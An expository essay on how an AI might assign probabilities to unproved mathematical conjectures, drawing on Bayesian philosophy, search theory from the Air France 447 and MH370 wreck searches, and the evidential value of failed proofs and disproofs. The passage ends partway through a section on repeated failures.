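# How an AI should set credences in mathematical claims it cannot yet prove

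## What it means to be uncertain about a mathematical claim

A *conjecture* is a precise mathematical statement that someone has proposed and nobody has yet proved or disproved. A *proof* derives the statement from accepted axioms, and a *disproof* derives its negation from them. If the statement concerns all objects of some kind, such as all even numbers, one *counterexample*, an object for which it fails, is enough to disprove it. The conjecture is true or false all along, but people and machines that need the answer before a proof exists must rely on a *credence*, a degree of belief written as a probability between 0 and 1. Mathematicians and philosophers of probability have asked since the middle of the twentieth century how to set this credence and which kinds of evidence should change it. The question has become more practical now that AI systems search for proofs and refutations.

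The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has issued encryption standards, including ML-KEM, that should withstand attack by quantum computers. Their security depends on certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) being too hard for any quantum computer to solve in a practical amount of time, which nobody has proved. Waiting for a proof is risky because, as Martin notes in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), some of the data that an eavesdropper collects today could still do damage a decade from now. At the end of November 2026, the AI company Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results found by an internal version of its Claude model. One describes a new quantum attack on the standards, which would need many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three support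 the security of lattice encryption.

Anyone who relies on ML-KEM therefore has to revise a credence in an unproved claim, using evidence both for and against it. Otto's *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (2026) covers the launch of the Cryptography Incident Review Group. The group wants AI labs to share the attacks they have tried, the systems that withstood them, and the computing power and research effort they spent on each, according to *AI破解重要加密算法传闻搅动密码学界* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 科技日报 (Science and Technology Daily). That request makes sense only if a failed attack, after a known amount of effort, is evidence about the claim.

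*Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) defines a credence in the usual way, as a fair betting price. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in a conjecture regards 70 cents as a fair price for buying or selling a ticket that pays one dollar if the conjecture is true and nothing if it is false.

### Bayes' rule and a far digit of π

Bayes' rule fixes how a credence should change with evidence, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds on a claim are the credence divided by one minus the credence, so that a credence of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or one to four. The rule is:

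posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after considering it. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of the evidence if the claim is false.

MacFie's example is the digit of π at decimal place 10^100, which is far beyond what any computer can calculate. Suppose the claim is that this digit is 9. If an AI has no reason to favour any digit, its credence is 1/10 and the odds are 1 to 9. Now suppose a reliable informant says the digit is odd. The probability of hearing this is 1 if the digit is 9 and 4/9 if it isn't, because four of the other nine digits are odd. The likelihood ratio is therefore 9/4, the posterior odds are 1/9 × 9/4 = 1/4, and the credence rises to 1/5. Counting gives the same answer, since 9 is one of five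 odd digits.

The standard theory of probability rules out this calculation, although nothing in it looks objectionable. Under that theory, if one statement entails another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. The reasoner is certain of the definition of π, which entails every digit, so the probability that this digit is 9 must be 1 if it is 9 and 0 if it is not. Evidence cannot change either probability, because zero odds, whether for or against, stay at zero whatever multiplies them. The theory assumes that the reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it believes, which philosophers call *logical omniscience*.

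Corfield, in *Bayesianism in Mathematics*, describes some odd consequences of the standard theory. Even before Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, an ideal reasoner would have had to believe it at least as firmly as the axioms of set theory. Corfield also considers two bets on the trillionth decimal digit of π, which nobody had computed when he wrote (the 1999 record was about 206 billion digits). A sensible person would rather bet that the digit is between 0 and 8 than bet at the same odds that it is 9. But if the digit is 9, that preference is irrational under the standard theory. Leonard Savage, one of the theory's founders, admitted in 1967 that a person betting on a remote digit would have to compute it to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

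### Making room for evidence

George Pólya's *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954) collects patterns of inference from his own mathematical research. The most basic is that a conjecture becomes more credible when one of its consequences turns out to be true. *Bayesian perspectives on mathematical practice* (Franklin, 2020) also treats this pattern as fundamental. It follows from Bayes' rule. A true conjecture makes its consequence certain, so the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by the probability that the consequence would hold if the conjecture were false. A surprising consequence therefore supports the conjecture more than an expected one.

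Pólya would say only in which direction evidence should change a credence, because he thought the size of the change depends on the person. Corfield recounts that one of Pólya's central grounds for this was a mistake. Astronomers had used Newton's theory of gravitation to predict the position of an unknown planet, and they found Neptune there. Pólya put the prior probability of a planet within one degree of the predicted place at 1/180, the corresponding share of a circle. Bayes' theorem would then push the probability of Newton's theory above 1 unless it had started no higher than 1/180. No astronomer of the 1840s doubted Newton that much, so Pólya concluded that using numbers was unsafe.

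The physicist Edwin Jaynes found the mistake in Pólya's argument. Someone who already trusts Newton expects to see the planet, so 1/180 is the probability of the observation only under the rival hypothesis that there is one more planet somewhere along the ecliptic. The observation multiplies the odds on Newton against that rival by 180, so an astronomer who began at 9 to 1 in Newton's favour ends at 1,620 to 1. The correction doesn't affect Pólya's other arguments, which are mostly familiar worries about where priors come from. Jaynes himself saw little hope of getting numbers from Bayes' theorem for real scientific theories.

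Rough credences are sometimes enough to decide what to do. The French Academy of Sciences stopped reading manuscripts on squaring the circle before anyone had proved the construction impossible. In Corfield's reconstruction, the probability that an unknown author has a correct proof is the probability that the construction is possible, times the probability that the author has proved it if it is. Both factors were tiny, so the Academy didn't need precise values for either.

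Pólya's pattern can fail even as a guide to whether credence should rise or fall. Every number divisible by four is even, so by the pattern, learning that a hidden number is even should raise one's credence that it is divisible by four. But if one learns that it is even by learning that it is either 2 or 6, that credence should drop to zero. The pattern covers only a claim and its consequence, and a reasoner has to take account of everything it has learned.

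The usual axioms of probability give logically equivalent statements the same probability. The statistician I. J. Good kept numerical probabilities but required this only once the reasoner has seen that the statements are equivalent, so a probability can change through thought alone. One of his examples was chess, where the rules determine who wins a position with best play, but a player who cannot search every line can still give odds on the outcome.

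In *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), Ian Hacking allows people to give positive probability to anything they do not know to be false. He uses "know" strictly, so someone can know p, know that p implies q, and know the rule for inferring q, yet not know q because they have never made the inference. On its own, this would let people stay uncertain out of laziness. Hacking therefore also requires them to maximise expected utility, which means doing a calculation whenever its likely effect on the decision justifies the effort.

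Corfield argues from that requirement that the omniscience assumption should be dropped. The assumption requires a bettor to carry out unlimited deduction, he observes, but not to look down before betting on the colour of his own socks. A principle about the value of easily obtained information covers both cases, and omniscience then adds little beyond the advice to be a perfect mathematician.

On this view, a proof is evidence too. It is very strong evidence, but it can be wrong. Corfield quotes David Hume's remark that a mathematician's confidence in a new proof grows each time he goes over it, and grows again when his friends approve. Programs called proof checkers, such as Lean, now do much of this checking. They read a proof written in a formal language and accept it only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules.

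On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that all 175,187 modules passed a replay through Lean's kernel, its small trusted core, and that the main theorems rest on three standard axioms. A kernel check cannot establish that the formal statement is the one mathematicians have in mind. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that experts had vetted the statement and that two independent tools confirmed it was the one proved. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute anticipates an arduous effort before people understand the proof. A credence in the hypothesis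 can be very close to 1 without that understanding.

Six years earlier, while the hypothesis was still open, Franklin had used it to show the variety of evidence short of proof. He defends *objective logical probability*, the view that a body of evidence supports a conclusion to a fixed degree as a matter of logic, whether or not anyone can calculate it. To explain how evidence can partially support a theorem that it already entails, Franklin argues that two statements can stand in several logical relations at once. Before the Greeks developed geometry, someone who had measured many triangles with equal sides and always found equal angles had good inductive grounds for expecting equal angles in the next one. That inference remained good after geometers found that equal sides entail equal angles.

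Franklin's view explains well why inductive reasoning in mathematics is sound, but it means that the probability of a conclusion on given evidence can't obey all the usual axioms. Those axioms assign probability 1 whenever the evidence entails the conclusion, even if no one has discovered the entailment. The probability has to depend instead on which logical relations the reasoner has discovered, which in practice makes Franklin's view close to Good's.

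### The loss of coherence

Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane object in *What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?* (2012) that such credences lose the guarantees that made probability attractive. The best known guarantee is that if a reasoner's betting prices obey the probability axioms, no opponent can combine bets at those prices so that the reasoner loses whatever happens. Such prices are called *coherent*. Suppose, to adapt an example of Corfield's, that a reasoner has a credence of 0.6 that 91 is prime and 0.9 that 7 × 13 = 91. An opponent sells it a ticket on each claim that pays $1 if the claim is true. At the reasoner's prices the two tickets cost $1.50, and at most one can pay out, so the reasoner loses at least 50 cents.

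An AI that pays 0.6 for a bet that returns 1 if 91 is prime is certain to lose money, because 91 could not have been prime under any circumstances. Any price strictly between 0 and 1 on a mathematical claim with a settled truth value guarantees a loss for the buyer if the claim is false and for the seller if it is true. Strict coherence about mathematics therefore requires omniscience. A reasoner without it can't appeal to theorems that assume coherence, including the standard arguments for updating by Bayes' rule.

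An opponent who profits from a price of 0.1 on a digit of π has computed the digit, and, as Corfield says, bettors lose to people who know more in every subject, including elections. A clash among the reasoner's own prices is more serious, but incoherence comes in degrees. The sure loss in the example is a third of the money staked, and Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane have themselves developed measures of this kind. A limited reasoner can try to keep this proportion small and repair clashes as it finds them.

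An AI still needs a standard for judging which credences are better. MacFie proposes judging methods over a whole class of claims, under a limit on computing time. Judging a method on a single claim would be uninformative, since the best credence is the claim's truth value and a program might contain it by luck. One common score is the squared gap between the credence and the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false), with lower scores better. Suppose a tenth of the digits in a remote stretch of π are 9s. A method that gives each digit a 1/10 chance of being a 9 scores 0.09 on average, while always answering 0 scores 0.10 and always answering 1/2 scores 0.25. To do much better, a method would have to compute the digits, which the time limit rules out. *Logical induction*, a theory from 2016, offers a guarantee against exploitation by betting strategies that also have limited computing time. Neither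 approach restores the old guarantee, and the reason to trust a credence in a conjecture has to come from the record of the method that produced it.

### Claims that a finite calculation can refute

What counts as evidence also depends on the logical form of the claim. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If it is false, some even number is a counterexample, and a computer can confirm this by trying every pair of smaller primes. Such claims are *finitely refutable*. Each even number that passes this test is one fewer possible counterexample, and computers have checked a great many.

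Kurt Gödel wrote that one could already estimate the probability of another finitely refutable claim, that for each n, at least one digit of π between the n-th and the n²-th differs from 0. He said the probability converges to 1 as the verification goes further. The logician George Boolos wondered whether it made sense to ask what the probability was after a million cases, or after how many cases it would pass 0.999. MacFie takes up Boolos's question. Answering it requires a likelihood ratio, which depends on an estimate of how soon a counterexample would have appeared if there were one.

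Other conjectures cannot be refuted by checking cases. The twin prime conjecture states that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do, so for every number there is a larger pair. Refuting it would require showing that no pair occurs beyond some number, which no finite search can do. P ≠ NP has the same form. It states that for some problems a computer can check a proposed solution quickly but cannot find one quickly, where "quickly" means in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. If the claim is false, a program exists that finds solutions quickly. Showing that it is right and fast on all examples would take a proof, because running it can test only finitely many.

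A claim may also be *undecidable* from given axioms, meaning that it can be neither proved nor disproved from them. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent system of axioms that a machine can list, and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, leaves some statements undecidable. The standard example in set theory is the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Gödel showed that the usual axioms, if consistent, cannot refute it, and Paul Cohen showed that they cannot prove it. A statement that is undecidable from one set of axioms may be settled by a stronger set.

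MacFie points out that a bet on an undecidable claim has no defined outcome, and he restricts his theory to problems that an algorithm can decide. The difficulty is milder for claims that a finite calculation could refute. If Goldbach's conjecture were false, checking a counterexample would disprove it, so if the usual axioms cannot decide the conjecture, it is true. This argument does not work for the twin prime conjecture. Suppose a reasoner gives 0.80 to the existence of a proof, 0.05 to a disproof and 0.15 to neither, and trusts that the axioms prove nothing false. The reasoner's credence in Goldbach's conjecture must then be 0.95, but the same figures for the twin prime conjecture would allow any credence between 0.80 and 0.95.

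## How search planners learn from finding nothing

Planners searching for a wreck must decide how far an empty stretch of seabed should change the odds, a problem similar to Boolos's question about the evidence from a million checked cases. They can use Bayesian search theory, which the US Navy developed against German submarines in the Second World War. Gurley and Stone (2016) credit the US Coast Guard's search-planning software, which uses the theory, with helping to save scores of lives, including that of a fisherman who fell off a lobster boat near Long Island in 2013. Analysts also applied the theory to the search for the USS Scorpion, a submarine that vanished in the Atlantic in 1968. According to Keller's *Bayesian Search for Missing Aircraft* (2015), the wreck lay within 260 yards of the most probable cell on their map.

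### The update after an empty search

A planner divides the area into cells and gives each one a prior probability of containing the object, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Each cell also has a *detection probability*, q, the chance that a search of the cell finds the object if it is there.

Suppose searchers sweep a cell with prior p and find nothing. Either the object is somewhere else, which has probability 1 − p, or it is in the cell and they missed it, which has probability p(1 − q). The total probability of finding nothing is the sum of these, 1 − pq. Bayes' rule divides the probability of each possibility by that total:

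posterior of the searched cell = p(1 − q)/(1 − pq)

posterior of an unsearched cell with prior r = r/(1 − pq)

When a sweep finds nothing, the searched cell becomes less probable and the probabilities of the other cells all rise by the same factor. The empty sweep multiplies the odds on the searched cell by the likelihood ratio 1 − q, where q is the probability that the sweep would have found the target if it were there. The cell's probability drops to zero if q is 1 and stays the same if q is 0.

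Take three cells, A, B and C, with priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and let q be 0.8 in each. The planner starts with A, the most probable cell. The chance of finding nothing there is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, so after an empty sweep A's probability falls to 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17, while B's rises to 0.5 and C's to about 0.33. The planner then sweeps B, finds nothing, and divides by 0.6 again.

| | A | B | C |
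|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After an empty sweep of A | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| After an empty sweep of B as well | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.56 |

C, which nobody has searched yet, is now the most probable cell. A's probability has also recovered a little, because the failure in B makes it more likely that the searchers missed the object in A. If they sweep C next and find nothing, the probabilities return to exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, because they will have covered every cell equally well.

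These results depend heavily on q. If the planner believes q is 0.8 but the sonar is worse and q is really 0.4, the correct probabilities after sweeping A and B are 0.44 for A, 0.26 for B and 0.29 for C. The planner should search A again, but will search C instead.

### Where to search next

Searching the most probable cell is the best policy only if every sweep takes the same effort and is equally likely to detect the object if it is there. When cells differ in these respects, the planner can use a rule by the statistician David Blackwell: multiply each cell's current probability by its detection probability, divide by the effort needed to search it, and search the cell with the highest result. Repeating this with updated probabilities after each failure minimises the expected effort of finding the object. In the example, suppose a sweep takes three days in C and one day in A. After the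 two failures, the chance of success per day is 0.56 × 0.8/3, or about 0.15, in C and 0.22 in A. The planner should therefore return to A, even though the object is twice as likely to be in C.

Searchers can often divide their effort more finely than this, for instance by the hour. Bernard Koopman, working in the Navy's wartime research group, developed the theory for such cases, and Lawrence Stone extended it in the 1970s. Hong (2023), in *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan*, explains the best allocation using each location's rate of return, which is the probability that the object is there multiplied by the gain in detection probability from a little more effort. The planner always puts the next bit of effort where this rate is highest.

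In one of Stone's examples, an object is hidden in one of two cells, and y units of effort in the correct cell detect it with probability 1 − e^(−y). The first cell has a prior of 2/3. The searchers should put all their effort there until it reaches about 0.69 units, which gives an even chance of detecting the object if it is in that cell. If they have found nothing by then, the two cells are equally probable, and they should split any further effort evenly.

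An optimal plan of this kind maximises the chance of success calculated from the planner's prior, but the true chance depends on where the object is. After two units of effort in Stone's example, the planner calculates a 0.65 chance of having found the object. The true chance is 0.74 if it is in the first cell and 0.48 if it is in the second. Hong (2026) points out in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* that only a plan that put all its effort at the object's location would maximise the true chance at every moment, and making that plan would require already knowing the location.

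### Air France Flight 447

Air France Flight 447 disappeared over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, with 228 people aboard. Searchers found floating debris and bodies on the sixth day, but they did not find the wreck for almost two years. In July 2010 the French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, asked a team of search analysts to review all the evidence and the failed searches, and to map where the wreck was likely to be. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes how they did it.

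The aircraft had reported its position by satellite every ten minutes. From the time its messages stopped, the BEA worked out that it must have crashed within 40 nautical miles (74 km) of the last reported position, so the team gave that circle a probability of 1. Inside the circle, the prior was a weighted average of three distributions. The first, weighted 0.35, spread the probability evenly. The second, also weighted 0.35, concentrated it near the centre, because in nine earlier accidents in which crews lost control at cruising altitude, every aircraft had come down within 20 nautical miles. The third came from a simulation that moved the recovered bodies backwards in time, against the wind and current, to possible crash sites. It was weighted only 0.3 because the currents were so uncertain.

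Stone and colleagues had treated the drift results as a third, competing distribution for where the aircraft went. In retrospect, they thought they should have used those results as evidence, multiplying the average of the other two distributions by a likelihood at each point.

The team drew 75,000 points at random from the prior, each representing a place where the wreck might be, and gave them equal weights. After each failed search, it multiplied the weight of every point by one minus the probability that the search would have found a wreck there, then rescaled the weights to add up to 1. This is the update for cells, applied to 75,000 very small ones. The BEA's searchers had failed four times:

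| Failed search | Dates | Assumed detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft and ships looking for floating debris | 1–6 June 2009 | At most 0.3 |
| Ships listening for the flight recorders' beacons | 10 June–10 July 2009 | 0.77 within 1,730 metres of a search path |
| Sonar south of the last position | 27 July–17 August 2009 | 0.9 in the area covered |
| Sonar, mainly north and west of the last position | 2 April–24 May 2010 | 0.9 in most of the area covered |

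For the surface search, the team used Coast Guard tables on how easily an aircraft can spot a four-man raft, which is roughly the size of the piece of the crashed plane's galley that searchers found on the sixth day. According to the tables, the searchers were unlikely to go almost six days without seeing anything. The team therefore allowed a 70% chance that the search had been ineffective for some unknown reason, which capped the detection probability at 0.3.

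Each of the two flight recorders carried a beacon that should have given off a sound signal under water for about 40 days. Acoustic calculations gave a probability of at least 0.9 of hearing a working beacon within 1,730 metres. The team capped this at 0.9 because estimates from manufacturers and operators had tended to be optimistic in past searches. It also estimated, from earlier crashes, that a beacon had a 0.8 chance of surviving the impact. If the two beacons survived or failed independently, the chance of hearing at least one was 0.92. If they always survived or failed together, it was 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The team didn't know which was nearer the truth, so it took a weighted average, with one quarter of the weight on 0.92 and three quarters on 0.72, and got 0.77.

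The 0.9 for the sonar searches was also a judgement. The team considered it cautious because the 2009 sonar had picked up objects as small as oil drums. In *Search Analysis for the Underwater Wreckage of Air France Flight 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues report that they lowered it to 0.1 for some steep ridges in the 2010 search area.

A group of oceanographers had recommended where to begin the 2010 search. They traced bodies and debris back along estimated currents, discarded the tracks they considered outliers, and drew a rectangle that they gave a 95% probability of containing the wreck. Stone (2014) reports in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* that the analysts' own drift simulation, which allowed for more uncertainty in the winds and currents, put very little probability there.

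The team calculated that the underwater searches together had a 0.58 probability of finding the wreck, but only 0.29 if neither beacon had worked. The ships that listened for the beacons had concentrated on the planned flight path, including the area around the last reported position, so giving their failure full weight lowered the probability that the wreck was there. Because the team doubted that the beacons had worked, it produced an alternative map that assumed they had been silent and ignored the listening search. On this map, the area near the last position was again among the most probable.

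The BEA resumed the search near the centre of the circle and found the wreck a week later, on 3 April 2011, at a depth of about four kilometres. Published accounts differ on which map guided the search. Keller, a member of the team, says that the BEA chose the one that assumed the beacons were silent. According to the team's 2014 paper, the BEA used the one that took the listening search into account. The wreck was in a high-probability area of the silent-beacon map, on seabed that the listening ships had covered thoroughly.

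The BEA later recovered a flight recorder with its beacon still attached. The beacon gave no signal even when connected to a fully charged battery, which suggests that the crash had destroyed it. If the other beacon was dead too, the true detection probability q of the listening search was zero, and its failure should have left the map unchanged. The team had instead used an overestimate of 0.77, which multiplied the weight of the wreck's true location by 0.23, cutting it by a factor of more than four relative to places where nobody had listened.

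A detection probability of 1 would have been far worse. Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, observes that if the analysts had considered the area cleared and built this into the prior, nobody would have found the wreck. Once a cell's probability is zero, failed searches elsewhere cannot raise it.

Stone agrees that producing two maps was not the best way to handle the doubt. The team should have calculated a joint distribution over the wreck's location and the state of the beacons, so that hearing nothing would update both. The published figures are enough for a rough version. They imply a prior probability of 0.16 that neither beacon worked, and a probability of 0.59 that the listening ships would hear nothing. Silence was certain if both beacons were dead, so Bayes' rule raises the probability that both were dead from 0.16 to 0.16/0.59,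 or about 0.27.

Stone and colleagues believe that the failure to use Bayesian methods in 2010 delayed the discovery by up to a year. This claim is hard to verify and comes from the people who drew the successful maps. Welsh notes that the earlier planners also relied on assumptions and information, and that differences in these may have mattered more than the technique. He adds that a Bayesian analysis accounts only for the uncertainties analysts choose to include, and he asks whether the team allowed for uncertainty in its own scenario weights. The search is good evidence that the method can work with rough, subjective inputs, but it's a single case, and the doubt about the beacons mattered as much as the formula.

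### When the object may be off the map

The BEA could be confident that Flight 447 lay inside its circle. Planners who lack that confidence can add another cell for everywhere outside the map. Since nobody searches that cell, its detection probability is zero, and its probability of containing the target rises with every failed search. Suppose it starts at 0.1 and the cells on the map share the other 0.9. One complete but unsuccessful sweep of the map with q = 0.8 raises it to 0.36, and a second, independent failure raises it to 0.74. If it had started at zero, no number of failed sweeps would raise it, and the planner would never have a reason to search beyond the map.

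This calculation can show that the map is too small, but not where to extend it. To decide that, planners have to return to the assumptions behind the prior, as they did in the search for Malaysia Airlines Flight MH370, which vanished on 8 March 2014 on its way from Kuala Lumpur to Beijing. Radar last detected the aircraft about six hours before it crashed, and Keller lists search areas from 60,000 to 1,120,000 square kilometres, compared with 17,240 for Flight 447. After the last radar contact, the main evidence came from the aircraft's automatic exchanges with a communications satellite. The final exchange places it somewhere along a curve across the southern Indian Ocean, which investigators call the seventh arc.

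The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) led the first underwater search for MH370. Before starting work, each vessel had to show that its sonar could detect five targets on a purpose-built test range at a depth of 650 metres. Rough terrain left gaps in the towed sonar's coverage, and underwater drones filled many of them. The ATSB's *MH370* (2016) gives an overall confidence of more than 95% that the search would have detected the debris field if it had been in the area.

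The failed search changed what analysts believed about the flight. Australian defence scientists had simulated it under five autopilot modes, which they initially treated as equally likely. The satellite data favoured two modes that generally took the aircraft to the southern end of the search area. When the sonar found no wreck there, the other three modes, which took it further north, became more likely. Debris also suggested a crash further north. A wing part had reached the island of La Réunion in July 2015 and other pieces had turned up around Africa, but nobody had found any on the Australian coast. Simulations of ocean drift fitted this pattern best if the aircraft had crashed near latitude 35° south.

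In November 2016 a panel of experts identified about 25,000 square kilometres, mostly north of the ATSB's priority area, and concluded that searching it would exhaust the prospective places. The analysts had removed the searched areas from their map, as if q were 1 and the sonar could not have missed the wreck. If q is 95%, this makes little difference while promising places remain. But each time one of those places is searched and found empty, the neglected chance that the sonar missed the wreck becomes a larger share of the remaining probability.

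The ATSB-led search ended in January 2017, after covering 120,000 square kilometres. In 2018 Ocean Infinity, a marine robotics company, searched an area immediately to the north, according to the ATSB's *MH370 search overview*. Gartland (2026) reports in *Ocean Infinity’s search for MH370 due to resume on December 6* that the company scanned more than 112,000 square kilometres without finding the aircraft. Further expeditions in 2025 and 2026 brought the company's total to more than 140,000 square kilometres, again with no result.

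Ocean Infinity began searching again on 6 December 2026 and plans to work intermittently for a total of 60 days. Its contract runs until 30 June 2027, and Malaysia will pay it US$70 million if it finds the wreck and nothing otherwise, according to ABC News' *Malaysia resumes search for MH370 airliner missing for 12 years* (2026). Xinhua's *Malaysia confirms resumption of search for MH370 wreckage* (2026) gives the remaining area as 7,428.54 square kilometres.

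Edwards (2026), in *Malaysia sets out timeline as MH370 search resumes*, reports that Malaysia's transport ministry describes the target area as the one most likely to contain the aircraft but has not given coordinates. Even the most likely remaining area may have a low probability of containing it. Gartland lists several rival proposals, including one centred near latitude 29° south that nobody has searched, and mentions investigators who doubt that the aircraft reached the southern Indian Ocean at all. If the new search fails, all of these possibilities should become more probable, and so should the possibility that the wreck lies in an area already searched.

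### When the method works

Hong proves that if a planner follows the optimal plan, the true chance of finding the object approaches 1 as the effort grows, given two assumptions. The object must lie somewhere the prior gives some probability, and enough effort at any location must make detection there practically certain. A planner can meet the first assumption by drawing a boundary that surely contains the object, as the BEA did for Flight 447. The second fails if the chance of detection levels off below 1 however long the searchers try, as it would for sonar if a ridge hid the wreck from every direction.

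The theory also assumes that the detection probability is known from physical laws or repeated tests. The ATSB's test range came close to meeting this assumption, but the Flight 447 team often had to rely on judgement. Planners who rely on judgement can repeat the calculation with several values of q. If the best place to search changes, as it did between A and C in the example, their decision depends on a number they haven't measured.

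Planners can apply the formula repeatedly to the same cell only if the failures are independent or they model what the failures have in common. The Flight 447 team multiplied a point's weight by 0.23 for each listening path that had passed within range, which makes the probability of hearing nothing on two paths about 0.05. But the failures were not independent, because a dead beacon is silent on every pass. If each pass has an independent chance of missing a working beacon, the team's own estimates of beacon survival give a probability of about 0.17, more than three times as high. The team avoided this mistake in the surface search by applying its 70% allowance for an ineffective search to all the flights together. Failed attempts to prove a conjecture can also have a common cause, since mathematicians often try the same methods.

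## What failed proofs and failed disproofs are worth

An open conjecture may have a proof if it is true, or a disproof if it is false. Mathematicians have searched for both and found neither. How far this should move a credence depends on two detection probabilities. Let *a* be the probability that the effort so far would have produced a proof if the conjecture were true, and let *b* be the probability that it would have produced a disproof if the conjecture were false.

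### The two-sided update

If the conjecture is true, no correct disproof exists, so the effort ends with nothing exactly when it fails to produce a proof. The probability of this is 1 − a. If the conjecture is false, the probability of ending with nothing is 1 − b. Bayes' rule then gives:

posterior odds = prior odds × (1 − a)/(1 − b)

Failed disproofs raise the credence because a larger b shrinks the denominator of the likelihood ratio, (1 − a)/(1 − b), while failed proofs lower it because a larger a shrinks the numerator. If a and b are equal, the credence doesn't change, however large they are. Suppose an AI starts with a credence of 0.5, which is odds of 1, and estimates a at 0.3 and b at 0.6. The likelihood ratio is 0.7/0.4 = 1.75, so the credence rises to 1.75/2.75, or about 0.64. With the two values swapped, the ratio is 0.4/0.7 and the credence falls to about 0.36.

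| a (chance of proof if true) | b (chance of disproof if false) | Credence, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

In both of the last two rows, b exceeds a by 0.10, but that gap hardly matters early in the search and matters a great deal once the searchers have tried almost everything.

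Both numbers depend on how hard each side is and on where people have put their effort. If everyone has tried to prove a conjecture and nobody has looked for a counterexample, b is close to zero, and the failure to find a proof should lower the credence.

The forum post *What should a Bayesian do given probability of proving X vs. of disproving X?* considers a simpler rule, which divides the chance that someone will eventually prove the claim by the chance that someone will settle it either way. Suppose the credence is 0.9, and future work has a 0.1 chance of finding a proof if the claim is true and a 0.8 chance of finding a disproof if it is false. The chance of an eventual proof is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the chance of an eventual disproof is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the rule gives 0.09/0.17, or about 0.53, instead of 0.9. The rule returns the right credence only when a true claim is as likely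 to be proved as a false one is to be disproved. For a claim that people could disprove but never prove, it always gives zero, a problem the post raises.

### Measuring b on logic problems

Horvitz and Klein (1995), in *Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth*, measured b for a class of problems in propositional logic, where statements combine simple propositions using "and", "or" and "not". Their program had to decide whether a conclusion follows from some premises. It searched for a counterexample, which is an assignment of truth values that makes the premises true and the conclusion false. If none exists, the conclusion follows.

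The program works with a list of clauses, each offering several alternatives, such as "p or not-q or r". It has to pick one alternative from every clause without picking both a proposition and its negation. Horvitz and Klein call a complete set of picks a path, and a path without a contradiction is open. Each problem had 20 clauses with three alternatives apiece, which makes 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, paths. When two picks contradict each other, the program can discard every path that starts with the same picks. A contradiction at the fifth clause, for instance, removes 3^15 paths, or about 14 million. The program can add up the discarded paths to calculate what fraction of the search it has completed.

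Horvitz and Klein generated 750 such problems at random, using four propositions. In 30% of them no path was open, so the prior probability that the conclusion followed was 0.3. The program can confirm that a conclusion follows only by finishing the search, so a is zero until the end. When the conclusion did not follow, the program had found an open path in 80% of problems after 40% of the search, so they estimated b as 0.8. If the program has found no open path by that point, the likelihood ratio is 1/0.2 = 5, and the odds that the conclusion follows rise from 3/7 to 15/7, which is a credence of 0.68.

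They then reran the same problems with a better search order, sorting the alternatives within each clause beforehand. After 40% of the search, the program missed an open path in only 8% of the problems that had one. The likelihood ratio was 12.5 and the credence 0.84. The prior and the fraction searched were the same, so the whole difference came from the search finding counterexamples more reliably.

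The value of b can be much higher than the fraction searched because one counterexample usually corresponds to many open paths. With a single open path in a random place, b would have been only 0.4. But paths that begin with the same picks tend to be open or closed together, so many open paths may raise b only as much as a few independent ones would.

A program may also have to act before it finishes. Suppose that acting on the conclusion when it is false is three times as bad as failing to act on it when it is true. By Horvitz and Klein's rule, the program should act if its credence is above 3/4. After 40% of the search, it should act only if it used the better order. It should keep searching only if the expected improvement in its decision outweighs the harm from the delay.

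These were toy problems with four propositions, so a computer could check all 16 possible assignments of truth values. The experiment is useful because Horvitz and Klein measured both the prior and b on the same kind of problem the program was solving, which nobody can do for a famous conjecture.

The method is weaker in first-order logic, which adds "for every" and "there exists" and is needed for most mathematical claims. A prover in this logic has to substitute particular objects into general statements, and each substitution can create further objects to substitute. The search space grows as the program works, so the program can't calculate what fraction it has covered. Horvitz and Klein suggest putting a probability distribution on the size of the space. In their example, if the program were equally likely to have covered 40% of the space or almost none of it, b would drop from 0.8 to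 0.4, and the credence from 0.68 to 0.42.

### Why repeated failures count for less than they seem

Suppose each attempt to refute a claim has a 0.2 chance of finding a counterexample if there is one. If the attempts are independent, the chance that ten of them all miss an existing counterexample is 0.8^10, or about 0.11. Ten failed attempts therefore raise a credence of 0.5 in the claim to about 0.90.

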